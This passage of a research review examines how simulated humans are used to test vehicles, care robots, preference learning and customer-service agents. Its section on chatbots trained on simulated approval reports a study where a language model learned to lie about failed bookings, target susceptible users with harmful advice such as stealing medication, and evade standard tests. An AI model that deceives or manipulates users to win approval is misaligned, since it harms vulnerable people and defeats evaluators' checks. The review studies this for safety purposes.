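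Real people don't have one fixed delay. Evidence accumulation models assume that a person's evidence for acting, D, builds up noisily until it reaches a boundary, at which point the person brakes or steps out:

dD = v dt + σ dW

Here v is the average rate at which evidence builds up, dt is a short time interval, and σ dW is random noise. If D starts at zero, v is constant and there is a single boundary at a, the average decision time is a/v. When evidence builds up half as fast, perhaps because the car ahead is slowing gently, the average decision time doubles and the spread of decision times nearly triples. The slowest reactions are the most dangerous, so a simulator that gives everyone the average delay leaves out much of the risk.

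*Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026) reviews 28 publications that apply evidence accumulation models to traffic. Several comparisons found that these models described the timing of responses better than a fixed delay did, but they didn't consistently beat other kinds of models. Most of the publications tested their models only on the data used to fit them. Most of those that estimated parameters also pooled data across participants, which makes it hard to say how slow the slowest people are.

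*Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) compares its simulated driver with a broader range of data, including a meta-analysis of braking times, decelerations recorded in real traffic and a British driving-simulator study. But the researchers adjusted the model by hand to reproduce human behavior in two of their three scenarios, so a good match in those two is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

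*A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) reports that its researchers knew of no study that had validated IDM or another of the most common driver models on real traffic for use in cars that plan around other drivers' responses. The paper also warns that people can behave differently in a realistic driving simulator than on the road, so matching simulator data isn't enough to validate a model.

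### Bracing before a crash

Automatic emergency braking moves the people inside a car before a crash, and they may be leaning forward or already tense when they meet the airbag. Crash dummies can't tense up, as *Estimating the Effects of Awareness on Neck-Muscle Loading in Frontal Impacts* points out, but volunteers who brace for gentle impacts and sudden maneuvers move less.

Active human body models add muscles and a controller for them. *Investigating sources for variability in volunteer kinematics in a braking maneuver* describes how the controller works in two widely used models, GHBMC and THUMS. The controller compares the angle between head and chest with a reference posture and activates the neck muscles in response to the difference. It does the same for the lower back, using the angle between chest and pelvis. A tester can use such a model to estimate how far emergency braking shifts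 a passenger towards the dashboard, whereas a passive dummy would give the wrong distance.

The evidence for these controllers comes from volunteers in real cars. *Predicting occupant head displacements in evasive maneuvers* tuned and evaluated two neck controllers using one group of 20 volunteers who experienced hard braking and another of 21 who also experienced lane changes. The researchers used only the men's data from the first group.

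Hard braking in an upright seat may be a fairly easy test for a muscle model. In *Responses of Vehicular Occupants During Emergency Braking and Aggressive Lane-Change Maneuvers*, average-sized men and small women in upright seats had similar maximum forward head movements, and the researchers suspected that the belt, rather than muscles, limited these movements. If so, a model with poor muscles and a good belt could still match the data. In reclined seats, the belt restrained people less and their movements varied more, so comparing a model with those data is probably more informative.

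When the car braked, volunteers in upright seats also tended to keep looking straight ahead. The volunteers didn't seem to be simply holding their starting posture, which is what the controllers simulate. A controller that acts to restore the original angle between head and chest might produce much the same movement for an attentive passenger but the wrong movement for one who is reading.

Other occupants need different models. *Age Differences in Occupant Motion during Simulated In-Vehicle Swerving Maneuvers* found that children used their muscles more than adults did, especially in the neck. Drivers are hard to model because their arms push against the steering wheel, and according to *Development of a shoulder muscle feedback controller for human body models*, only a few models can predict how drivers move.

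### Learned reactions

A model trained on recorded traffic can learn behavior that nobody wrote down as a rule, such as edging around a turning car. Peng and colleagues replaced nuPlan's IDM cars with a learned model and repeated the benchmark. They also replayed the original human driver's path through both kinds of traffic. The path scored 76 among IDM cars and 94 among the learned ones. Since a human drove that path in real traffic, the low score suggests that IDM cars behave unlike the real cars around that driver. This check favors the learned traffic, though, because only the learned cars that interact most with the car under test react to it, and the rest follow the recording.

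On a set of difficult scenarios, replacing IDM cars with learned ones reversed the order of two leading planners. PDM-Hybrid, which relies partly on hand-written rules, beat the fully learned Diffusion-Planner 76 to 69 among IDM cars but lost 67 to 76 among learned ones. On randomly chosen scenarios, PDM-Hybrid stayed ahead. Peng and colleagues consider the learned traffic the fairer test. They may be right, but Diffusion-Planner uses the same type of neural network as the learned traffic, which could help it. Nobody checked either ranking on real roads.

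*Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC* reports that Hagedorn and colleagues (2025) similarly replaced IDM traffic with a learned model and concluded that IDM traffic makes planners look better than they are. But in Peng and colleagues' results, most of the learned planners scored higher after the IDM cars were replaced. The choice of learned traffic model evidently matters.

Recordings of ordinary traffic contain few near-crashes, so a model trained on them has few examples to learn from of how people react to danger. Wang, Ebel and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*, instead trained a simulated pedestrian by trial and error, with rewards that balance safety against time and effort. To mimic human limits, they made it see only some of the cars, misjudge distances, reconsider its movement every 0.3 seconds and take another 0.35 seconds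 on average to change it.

They also listed ten crossing behaviors that researchers have documented in real people, including hesitating, growing impatient and turning back. Their model reproduces all ten, while none of the eight earlier models or types of model they compared it with covered more than four. Turning back matters for safety because a car that expects a pedestrian to keep walking may try to pass behind her. But the researchers checked whether each behavior varies with traffic as it does in people, which is a weaker test than whether it occurs as often. The model is therefore better suited to finding failures than to estimating a collision rate.

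A simulated person who learns alongside the robot is a more doubtful stand-in for a real person. In *Assistive Gym*, Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues (2019) trained simulated patients to move in ways that helped the robot assist them, and task success rose by 30.4% on average. Such a patient has practised with that one robot and has exactly the same goal. Testing a robot only with its training partner can be misleading. In *Habitat 3.0* (2023), a robot that had learned to tidy a house with a single simulated partner succeeded 98.5% of the time with that partner, but only 50.9% with a mixed group of simulated partners, most of them unfamiliar.

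### Live people in virtual reality

Virtual reality lets a live person react to a simulated robot without risk of being hit. *Assistive VR Gym* (Erickson and colleagues, 2020) established this approach for care robots. Before the formal study, lab members put on headsets and found that robots trained on motionless patients often failed even to approach the body when they were supposed to scratch an itch or wash an arm.

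The simulated patients had a fixed torso height and a rigid waist, so the researchers retrained the robots on torsos of 50 to 70 centimetres for men and 44 to 64 for women, with the waist bent by up to 10 degrees in any direction. Eight volunteers then tried the original and retrained versions. The table gives the success rates for the PR2 and Jaco robots.

| Task | PR2, simulated patients | PR2, people | PR2 retrained, people | Jaco, simulated patients | Jaco, people | Jaco retrained, people |
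|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding | 77% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 63% | 45% |
| Drinking | 59% | 75% | 75% | 32% | 0% | 42% |
| Scratching | 35% | 25% | 45% | 48% | 0% | 62% |
| Washing | 13% | 0% | 0% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 46% | 50% | 55% | 46% | 16% | 37% |

With people, the Jaco's average fell from 46% to 16%, but the PR2's never fell that much. Erickson and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the robots' positions. Software chose the best position for the PR2 beside each person, but the Jaco sat at a fixed point on the wheelchair, which presumably made it less able to cope with an unexpected body.

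More trials with the original simulated patients would not have exposed the fault, because a robot can rely on one exact torso height without penalty if every test patient has that height. Testing the original robots on the new, more varied patients might have exposed it, but someone first had to suspect that torso height mattered.

The new simulated patients still held a fixed pose throughout each trial, so for these tasks, variety between bodies seems to have mattered more than lifelike movement. Success in washing required wiping at least 30% of the markers on a person's arm. Both robots got closer to this after retraining, but neither managed it with anyone.

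The volunteers were able-bodied, aged 19 to 24, and trying to help the robot succeed. None had a tremor, a stiff shoulder or a reason to refuse. They couldn't feel the robot, so the study didn't test how people react to a painful touch, and they may have felt less fear in a headset than they would with a heavy machine near their face. Before each task they practised only with the retrained versions, which may have made those versions look better.

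With only eight volunteers, some of the differences could easily be due to chance. A PR2 with a true success rate of 13% at washing would still fail with all eight people about a third of the time. The Jaco's failure at scratching is stronger evidence of a real difference, since a robot with a true success rate of 48% would fail eight times in a row only about 0.5% of the time.

### Whether rankings survive

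A developer choosing between two robots can tolerate wrong success rates if the better robot still scores higher. *Habitat 3.0* offers some support for this. Thirty people used a keyboard and mouse to control a simulated person, who moved objects around a house either alone or with one of two robots. One robot had trained with a single partner and the other with several. As in the tests with simulated partners, the first robot saved people more effort overall and the second did a larger share of the work.

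The agreement is weaker than it sounds. With simulated partners, the first robot was only a few percentage points more efficient, and with real people the two robots' completion times didn't differ significantly. The second robot succeeded more often with simulated partners, by 72% to 51%, but real people finished the task every time with both robots. They worked out what the robot was doing and changed their plans, or moved out of its way. The robots collided with the simulated person in 12% and 13% of episodes, so the perfect success rate with real people didn't show that the robots were safe.

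Chao and colleagues also found that two handover systems ranked in the same order in simulation and reality. With simulated hands, one system succeeded in 63% of trials and the other in 55%. In an earlier study with six people, the rates were 82% and 80%, higher because people adjusted the object to help the robot. A two-point gap among six people is weak evidence of a ranking, and with only two systems the order would match half the time by chance. The comparison with people also left out the main safety measure, how often the robot touched the hand. In simulation, the more successful system did so in 14% of trials and the other in 9%, but nobody checked whether this difference held with real hands.

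In *Assistive VR Gym*, tests with simulated patients ranked the two robots differently from tests with people. The robots tied at 46% with simulated patients, but the PR2 was far ahead with people. For scratching, the order reversed. This is probably because the simulation's error hurt one robot much more than the other. Helpful people can make up for many robots' mistakes to a similar degree, but they could do little to help an arm that moved behind the wheelchair instead of towards the itch.

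## Preferences: what people want and what they count as harm

A robot arm that reaches the itch can still scratch too hard, or start before the person has asked. Many simulators score such outcomes with a formula for what the simulated person wants. The formula can determine whether a tester counts a hard push as harm or as a minor flaw in a successful attempt. If the robot is trained on the same formula, the formula also affects how hard the robot pushes.

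### A weighted sum of dislikes

In Assistive Gym, Erickson and colleagues add a preference score to the robot's reward for the task at every time step:

preference score = −(w₁C₁ + w₂C₂ + … + w₇C₇)

Each C measures something a patient might dislike, and each weight w sets how much it counts.

| What the robot does | Weight |
|---|---|
| Moves its hand fast | 0.25 |
| Pushes on the body away from the target | 0.01 |
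| Pushes with more than 10 newtons near the target | 0.05 |
| Spills food or water on the person | 1 |
| Lets food or water enter the mouth fast | 1 |
| Pulls clothing against the body | 0.01 |
| Presses hard with a large tool | 0.01 |

Erickson and colleagues call these preferences a baseline and don't derive the weights from data on patients. They also switch terms on or off for each task, so a robot can't lose points for a harm whose term is off.

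Small changes to a weight can reverse a verdict. Suppose two feeding policies produce the following invented totals over a meal.

| | High force | Spills | Speed | Penalty, force weight 0.05 | Penalty, force weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 10 | 4 | 8 | 6.5 | 7 |
| Policy B | 60 | 1 | 8 | 6 | 9 |

Policy B looks safer at the default weight of 0.05 on force because it spills less, but at 0.1 policy A looks safer because it pushes less. The order switches at 0.06, so a tester would need to know quite precisely how much the patient dislikes force to say which policy is better for her. Patients could reasonably disagree about which is better, for example if one has fragile skin and another hates stained clothes.

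A weighted sum also lets a robot make up for one harm by avoiding another, or by completing the task. The German insurers' force limits don't allow this, since a robot that exceeds one fails however little it spills. A tester can avoid much of the problem by reporting force, spills and speed separately, then checking whether the ranking stays the same across a plausible range of weights.

The way a penalty is defined can bias a comparison between robots. Assistive Gym's speed penalty adds the speeds of the robot's left and right hands, and it counts a one-armed robot's only hand twice. A one-armed robot therefore gets twice the speed penalty of a two-armed robot that does the same job with one hand and keeps the other still.

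### Simulated people who choose

Some simulated people express their preferences by choosing. In preference-based reinforcement learning, a teacher watches two short clips of a robot and picks the better one. Software infers a reward formula from many such choices and trains the robot on it. Some tasks take thousands of choices, so developers often replace the human teacher with a script that chooses according to a hidden reward formula.

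Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built several such teachers. The perfectly consistent one always picks the clip with the higher total reward. The noisy one follows the Boltzmann choice formula:

P(choose A) = exp(βR_A) / [exp(βR_A) + exp(βR_B)]

Here R_A and R_B are the clips' total rewards, and β sets how consistent the teacher is. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she gets closer to always choosing the clip with the higher reward. If the two feeding policies have rewards of −6.5 and −6, a teacher with β = 1 prefers policy B 62% of the time, and a teacher with β = 10 prefers it 99% of the time.

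The short-sighted teacher gives each step of a clip 0.9 times the weight of the step after it, so in a 50-step clip, a spill at the first step counts only 0.6% as much as one at the last. This represents a short memory, whereas in most other work "short-sighted" means neglecting what comes later.

The mistaken teacher reverses the consistent choice 10% of the time. It is just as likely to err when one clip shows a disaster as when the two clips are almost equally good, which is when a noisy teacher makes most of its errors.

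Lee and colleagues tested two learning methods on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both methods did fairly well with the consistent teacher but often poorly with the noisy and mistaken ones. A developer who tried only the consistent teacher would probably overestimate how well a robot learns from people. On a difficult four-legged walking task, teachers that could declare a tie or skip a pair were more useful than the consistent teacher, which always had to choose.

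The learning methods assumed that teachers follow the Boltzmann formula, so the noisy teacher probably caused trouble because her answers carried less information, not because the methods modeled her wrongly. Collecting more answers could largely fix this.

Real people differ from scripted teachers in ways that random noise doesn't capture. *Preference Transformer* (2023) describes a pair of clips in which a four-legged robot has to reach a goal. The scripted teacher preferred the clip where the robot was closer to the goal, although it had flipped over, while the human teacher preferred the other clip. The script's reward formula didn't account for falling over, so the script would make this choice every time.

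The same work compares three ways of learning a reward, using scripted teachers and human ones, who were the researchers themselves. These are the average scores on hopping and walking tasks:

| Reward model | Scripted teachers | Human teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Scores each moment separately | 80 | 62 |
| Takes earlier moments into account | 86 | 71 |
| Preference Transformer | 80 | 84 |

The model that ranked first with scripted teachers ranked second with human ones, but only because of one hopping dataset, where scores varied by roughly 30 points or more between runs. Without that dataset, Preference Transformer ranks first with both kinds of teacher. This is decent evidence that tests with scripted teachers can give a misleading picture of how well a method works, but weak evidence that they rank methods wrongly.

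The error also isn't always in the same direction. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) reports one method that did much worse with scripted teachers than with human ones. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the average scores were similar, at 78.6 with scripted teachers and 75.5 with human ones, but on one walking task the scores were 108 and 91. A developer therefore can't correct for scripted teachers by subtracting a fixed amount.

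Researchers still commonly simulate a user as a formula with weights, plus random mistakes. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) gives its users different weights, which improves on simulating a single average person, and then alters 16% or 28% of their answers. This tests whether a method tolerates disagreement and carelessness, but not what happens when people care about something the formula leaves out.

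### Learning from a wrong model of the person

A robot can also try to infer what a person wants from her actions, a technique called inverse reinforcement learning. This requires a model of how her wishes lead to her actions, and that model is always wrong to some extent. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) identifies which errors are harmless when the robot has unlimited data.

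If the robot assumes Boltzmann choices and only gets β wrong, it is still guaranteed to rank all behaviors correctly. If it only needs to find the best behavior, it can tolerate more error, as long as the person takes the best action more often than any other. Assuming that people always act optimally is much riskier, because any error then breaks the guarantee. Under almost any natural model, the guarantee also fails if the robot is wrong about how far ahead the person looks or what she expects her actions to do.

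Suppose a patient is doing a stretching exercise. Stopping now brings comfort that she values at 1, and continuing brings better mobility in eight weeks, which she values at 4 before discounting. If she discounts the future by 20% a week, the mobility is worth only 4 × 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.67 to her today, so she stops. A robot that assumes a discount of 1% a week infers that she values mobility at less than 1.08, because otherwise she would have continued. It therefore ranks stopping above continuing. If it used her actual values with its 1% discount, it would rate continuing at about 3.7 and stopping at 1.

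A patient may also not know her options. She may never ask for soup because she doesn't realize the robot can fetch it, and a robot that assumes she knows will conclude that she dislikes soup. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites work by Freedman and colleagues showing that this kind of error can be catastrophic.

Learning the model of the person from the same data doesn't solve the problem. Someone who wants soup and acts sensibly can behave exactly like someone who hates soup and always acts against her wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that favoring simple explanations isn't enough to tell such cases apart.

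Researchers disagree about how much damage a small error does. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that a person's behavior can differ from the robot's model of them by an arbitrarily small amount and still lead the robot to infer very wrong preferences. But their proof uses an artificial person who deviates from the model at exactly the actions the robot observes. They also proved that if the probabilities of actions depend on preferences in a sufficiently regular way, the average squared error in the inferred preferences is at most a constant times the average error in the model.

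They tested this with a game in which players land a spacecraft. Ten people played it, and many crashed because they didn't allow properly for gravity. As the researchers moved their model from near-perfect play towards how these people actually played, the inferred goal became more accurate. This is encouraging, but the goal was only a single number, the position of the landing pad. A patient's wishes about being washed are unlikely to be that simple.

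Skalse and Abate (2024) are more pessimistic, concluding that very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the inferred preferences. They also object to how Hong and colleagues measure the distance between two sets of preferences. If all the weights are tiny, reversing every sign barely changes the numbers but reverses every ranking. This objection is serious for safety tests because the ranking usually matters more than the numbers.

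If a simulated patient chooses by the same formula that the robot uses to interpret her, the robot's model of her is correct by construction, so the test can hide mistakes the robot would make in interpreting real patients. Testers can avoid this by giving her a discount rate different from the one the robot assumes, or a false belief about what the robot will do.

### Chatbots trained on simulated approval

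A chatbot trained to please simulated users can learn to harm some of them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained language model, on conversations with users who wanted one of four things: therapy-like support, help with a booking, advice on whether to try something risky, or answers to political questions.

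In most of these conversations, another copy of the same model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down, trained the chatbot on both, and repeated the process. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. The chatbot learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded. In one therapy conversation, it encouraged a pharmacist with a gambling problem to take medication from work and sell it, and advised her how to avoid being caught.

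In those runs, every user rewarded harmful replies, which is unrealistic for therapy, so the researchers made most therapy users give sensible ratings. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful replies, the chatbot learned to give such replies to those users and proper ones to the rest. If a harmful reply gains as much approval from a susceptible user as it loses from anyone else, giving it to everyone would lose 49 times as much approval as it gained. Training therefore favors a chatbot that can tell the two groups apart.

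The results depended on how Williams and colleagues wrote the simulated users. A language model gave the susceptible users traits such as being gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and a separate prompt made them reward harmful replies. In follow-up runs where half the users were susceptible, the researchers replaced gullibility with a liking for red and gave the other users a liking for blue. The chatbot still learned to target the susceptible users, and did so faster than when they were described as gullible. When both groups began with identical messages, the chatbot could distinguish them only during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others.

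However, training would not have reinforced harmful replies if no simulated user had rated them highly. Some situations were also contrived. The booking tool always failed, and users who took a harmful risk had a good experience that could raise the ratings they gave later. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this and say they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge, not how common it is. The experiments support that claim well, since it requires only that a few real users reward bad advice.

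The descriptions also affected what counted as harm. For milder topics, such as overeating and overspending, the language model judging the replies counted encouragement as harmful only if it had a description of the user as gullible. The researchers estimate that without this description, the highest possible harm score was about 85%. A lower score could therefore mean that the judge had less information about the user, not that the chatbot behaved better.

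Standard tests for flattery and offensive language did not detect the problem. The chatbot trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same on them as the original model. Adding safety examples didn't help much, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Filtering out conversations that another model flagged as harmful reduced some harms, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying and instead talked users out of the booking.

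Because of the cost and the ethical problems, Williams and colleagues didn't test real users. They point to a study by Wen and colleagues, also from 2024, in which training on human feedback led language models to mislead human raters on lower-stakes questions. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) cites a 2025 OpenAI disclosure that raised similar concerns about flattery.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes later experiments that measured manipulation on real people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, covering public policy, finance and health. It separates how often a model uses manipulative tactics from whether those tactics change what people believe and do. Simulated users can help with the first measurement, but the second needs real people, because how readily a simulated user changes her mind depends on her designers or the model that plays her.

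Splitting users into a susceptible minority and a safe majority may also be wrong. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) found that susceptibility changed with a message's framing, even on comparable tasks. Appeals to authority and emotion had the strongest effects, and some effects lasted at least a week. If susceptibility depends on framing, a simulated user who is always sensible could make a chatbot look safer than it is, because a real person who ignores a sales pitch may still give in to something that sounds like a doctor's warning.

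### Harms that people have to report

None of the seven terms in Assistive Gym's scoring formula covers embarrassment, loss of control or unwanted help. A robot can earn a high score for gently washing a woman's arm even if she wants it to stop because a visitor is watching. Better force sensors wouldn't detect this, because a person can welcome a touch one day and find the same touch humiliating on another.

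Assistive Gym's arm-lifting task shows how a formula can reward unwanted help. The robot earns points for lifting a patient's arm back onto the bed. Erickson and colleagues left this task out of their tests with patients who could move, because those patients could often lift the arm themselves. A real patient might lift it slowly and want to keep doing it without help, but the formula would still reward a robot that took over.

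Even the simulated patients who move never object, because Erickson and colleagues assume that people cooperate with help that benefits them. This assumption leaves out people who would rather wait for a nurse, eat later or do without.

Interviews can reveal such gaps before anyone writes a formula. Erickson and colleagues chose tasks that adults who need physical assistance commonly ask for help with. That is a good start, but a designer who knows that someone wants help with washing still needs to learn who should be present, whether the robot should ask first and how the person wants to stop it.

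The human evidence behind these models has mostly come from people unlike those being simulated, such as the young, able-bodied volunteers who answered Assistive VR Gym's questionnaire. Their answers are weak evidence about what an 80-year-old would find degrading.

Researchers can check the formula by showing pairs of recordings to disabled and older people who might use the robot, asking which they would prefer, and comparing their choices with the formula's. Scattered disagreements may be noise, but if most of them involve a robot that started without asking, the formula is probably missing a term. Some answers call for a fixed rule rather than another weight. For example, if people say the robot must always stop when told to, the formula should not let cleaner skin make up for continuing.

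Someone who depends on a care service may hesitate to criticize it, so it would help if the interviewer didn't work for the provider. Average ratings can also hide a serious objection. If nine people rate a washing robot 4 out of 5 and one rates it 1, the average is still 3.7, even though one person in ten may have found the experience intolerable.

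## How language-model users differ from real users

A language model that plays a customer gets most of its information about her from a prompt. The prompt contains her goal, facts the agent will have to ask for, sometimes a description of her personality, and instructions for when to end the conversation. In one retail task from *Lost in Simulation*, the customer has placed an order for more than $1,160 and realizes that her card has only $1,131 of credit left. She wants to split the payment between two cards. If that isn't possible, she would cancel the most expensive item, then try switching everything to the cheapest versions, and as a last resort cancel the whole order. The agent starts with none of this information.

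The language model fills in whatever the prompt leaves out about the simulated user, such as how carefully they read and how soon they lose patience. If a simulated customer never gives up, the agent has unlimited chances to correct its mistakes. In *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) told their simulated shoppers to leave if they became too annoyed, but many prompts mention only the user's goal.

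### The τ-bench test

The credit-card task comes from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The agent can read and change database records and has to follow the company's policies. It succeeds if the database ends up exactly as the task specifies and the agent's messages contain the information the customer asked for. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) calls this a rigorous, deterministic criterion, since it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the conversation.

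In 2026, two teams replaced the simulated customer with a person and kept the agent, the task and the scoring the same.

Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 adults in the United States to play the customers in all 165 tasks. Three separate groups each covered every task once, which gave 495 conversations. Then 31 language models played the same customers with the same agent, GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, and succeeded 77.8% of the time with the most lenient one. A developer using that simulator would have seen about 40% fewer failures than occurred with people.

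The researchers also combined six scores into a similarity index from 0 to 100. Four of the scores cover behavior: communication style, how customers give information, how they deal with uncertainty, and how they react to errors. The other two cover how often the agent succeeds and how customers rate it. For each behavior, the index compares the simulator's rate M with the human rate H:

similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

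For example, 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. On a scale where equal rates score 100, the similarity is 100 × 2 × 1 / 30, or about 7.

No simulator should be expected to score 100 overall, because groups of real people also differ from one another. When the researchers compared their three groups of people with one another, the index averaged 92.7, which serves as a ceiling for simulators. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. All 31 models are older than today's leading ones, so the current gap may be different.

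About two thirds of DeepSeek's shortfall on the index comes from communication style and ratings, and only about 4% from the agent's success rate. The relevant parts of the index therefore depend on whether a test checks if a chatbot sounds friendly or if it cancels the wrong flight.

### What simulated customers do differently

Simulated customers are more polite than real ones and volunteer more information. GPT-4o, playing the customer, used a word such as "please" or "sorry" in 49.0% of its messages, while people did so in 15.3% of theirs. In a task about returning an air purifier, the agent asked for a name and ZIP code. The human customer gave only those, the agent failed to find the account, and the conversation took eight customer messages. GPT-4o replied in full sentences, added that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three messages.

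Simulated customers who explain everything clearly make the agent's job easier. Tests that use them can therefore miss a failure that matters for safety, in which the agent misunderstands an incomplete message and acts on it.

Simulated customers also tend to go along with an agent that is making mistakes. In one airline task, the agent kept finding the wrong bookings when the customer wanted to change a New York to Chicago trip. The human customer refused and wrote "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o, playing the customer, apologized and asked for help finding the right booking, but also approved three extra bags on a Seattle to Dallas trip. Overall, GPT-4o switched to a different request or approach in 19.1% of its messages, compared with 8.4% for people.

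These percentages are rough because software counted matching words and phrases in all the customer's messages, whether or not the agent had just made a mistake. The researchers also chose the example conversations to illustrate the differences.

The people playing customers may have been easier to deal with than real customers. They stood to lose nothing if the agent canceled the wrong flight. A language model also screened out conversations when it classified the participant as not following the instructions or not answering the survey responsibly. One of the researchers checked 51 conversations by hand and found that the screening had rejected 6 of the 40 good ones. Real customers also skim and misread, so the screening may have removed some of the most realistic problems.

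### Simulated customers as judges

After each conversation, people filled in a survey about the agent, and the language models filled in the same one. GPT-5.1, the model Zhou and colleagues examined most closely, rated the agent's human-likeness higher than people did by 55% of the scale's length, and its overall performance higher by 18%. But it was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

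A developer who relied on these ratings would probably miss agents that irritate people. As with scripted teachers, subtracting a fixed amount wouldn't correct the ratings.

τ-bench's automatic score also disagrees with people. Of the conversations it counted as failures, people considered 70.6% successful. Of those it counted as successes, people considered 33% failures or only partly successful. Some of the blame lies with the benchmark, which accepts only one final state of the database even where another would satisfy the customer. But people can be wrong as well. A customer who thinks her flight is booked for the right day may not find out otherwise until she reaches the airport. For a test of harm, then, neither the database nor the customer's opinion is enough by itself.

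### Calibration error

Matching the overall success rate isn't enough to make a simulator accurate, because errors on different tasks can cancel out. Calibration error prevents this by comparing success rates within groups of tasks:

calibration error = w₁|h₁ − s₁| + w₂|h₂ − s₂| + … + w_M|h_M − s_M|

Here h is the agent's success rate with people in one group of tasks, s is its success rate with simulated users, and w is that group's share of the human conversations. Suppose a chatbot handles three equally common types of request:

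| Request | Success, simulated users | Success, people | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change an address | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| Exchange an item | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Split a payment | 10% | 30% | 20 points |

The average gap is 16.7 points, so that is the calibration error. The overall success rates are 53.3% and 50%, which look reassuringly close.

*Lost in Simulation* reported a similar result. Seshadri and colleagues ran the τ-bench retail tasks five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They then chose 18 tasks, three from each of six difficulty levels, ranging from tasks the agent always failed to tasks it always completed. People in four countries each did four of these tasks with the same agent. The success rate on the 18 tasks was 50.0% with simulated customers and 45.2% with Americans, a gap of 4.8 points, but the calibration error was 15.1 points.

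Some of that error is due to chance. Because the formula ignores the sign of each gap, random variation can only add to the error. With about 400 human conversations spread over six levels, even a perfect simulator would have a calibration error of up to about 5 points. With 160 conversations, the error could be around 8 points.

Zhou and colleagues found a calibration error of 8.1 points between their groups of people. A few simulators matched or came close to that figure, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored only 60.3 on the similarity index. GPT-5.1 scored 73.5 on the index but had a calibration error of 17.2 points. A simulator that sounds more like a real customer can therefore give much less accurate success rates.

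### Errors in both directions

Simulated customers can make an agent look either better or worse than it is, so developers can't treat every simulated score as an upper limit. In *Lost in Simulation*, the agent never succeeded on the hardest tasks with simulated customers, but succeeded 30.8% of the time with real American users. On moderately difficult tasks, it succeeded 60% of the time in simulation and 39.0% with people.

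The way the researchers sorted the tasks probably exaggerates the result for the hardest ones. They put a task in the hardest group if the simulated customer failed it five times in a row, and some of those failures would have been bad luck. A simulated customer with a true success rate of 30% on a task has about a one-in-six chance of failing it five times in a row. Repeating the simulations after sorting the tasks would have given a fairer comparison.

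Luck doesn't explain the overestimate on the moderate tasks. If luck had put some tasks in the 60% group, a second set of simulations would probably have moved the group's average towards the 68% for all retail tasks, and so further from the human figure.

Conversations with simulated and human customers also failed for different reasons. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with each type of customer, matched for difficulty. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers and 24.5% of those with humans. They blamed the customer alone for 40% of the simulated failures and 62.2% of the human ones, in which people had misunderstood something or followed only part of the instructions. A developer who studied only simulated failures would spend too much time on the agent's mistakes and too little on helping it handle confused customers.

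### Whose conversations the simulators predict

The agent in *Lost in Simulation* succeeded 50.6% of the time with white Americans who said they mainly spoke Standard American English, and 39.4% of the time with Black Americans who said they mainly spoke African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The difference remained statistically significant after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people aged 55 and over, where the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though that group included only 22 AAVE speakers.

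The calibration error was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Both groups were compared with the same simulated customers, so a developer who relied on them would have had a fair idea of how often the agent succeeds with the first group but would have greatly overestimated its success with the second. The difference between the two errors is too large to attribute to chance alone. But every AAVE speaker in the comparison was Black and every Standard American English speaker was white, so the study can't separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups.

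The researchers also compared people aged 18 to 34 in India, Kenya and Nigeria with Americans of the same age. Success rates ranged from 41.0% to 49.2% and didn't differ significantly between countries. Calibration errors ranged from 13.0 to 18.9 points, but with about 160 conversations per group, those differences could easily be due to chance.

### Changing the simulator or its prompt

In *Lost in Simulation*, a GPT-4o agent succeeded on 67.0% of retail tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. A company could therefore raise its agent's score by about nine percentage points by changing only the model that plays the customer.

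Changing the model that plays the user doesn't always affect scores that much. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a test in which agents use apps on a person's behalf, scores ranged from 39.2 to 44.5 across three OpenAI models playing the user. The simulated users mostly answer the agent's questions, and only 4 of 312 answers were wrong. The choice of model may matter less when the user has less to decide.

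Zhou and colleagues tried prompting the simulator to behave more like a person. On 50 tasks with GPT-5-mini, they told it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back, and show frustration when the agent made mistakes.

| | People | Standard prompt | Persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
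| Messages with emotional language | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Messages with a long dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
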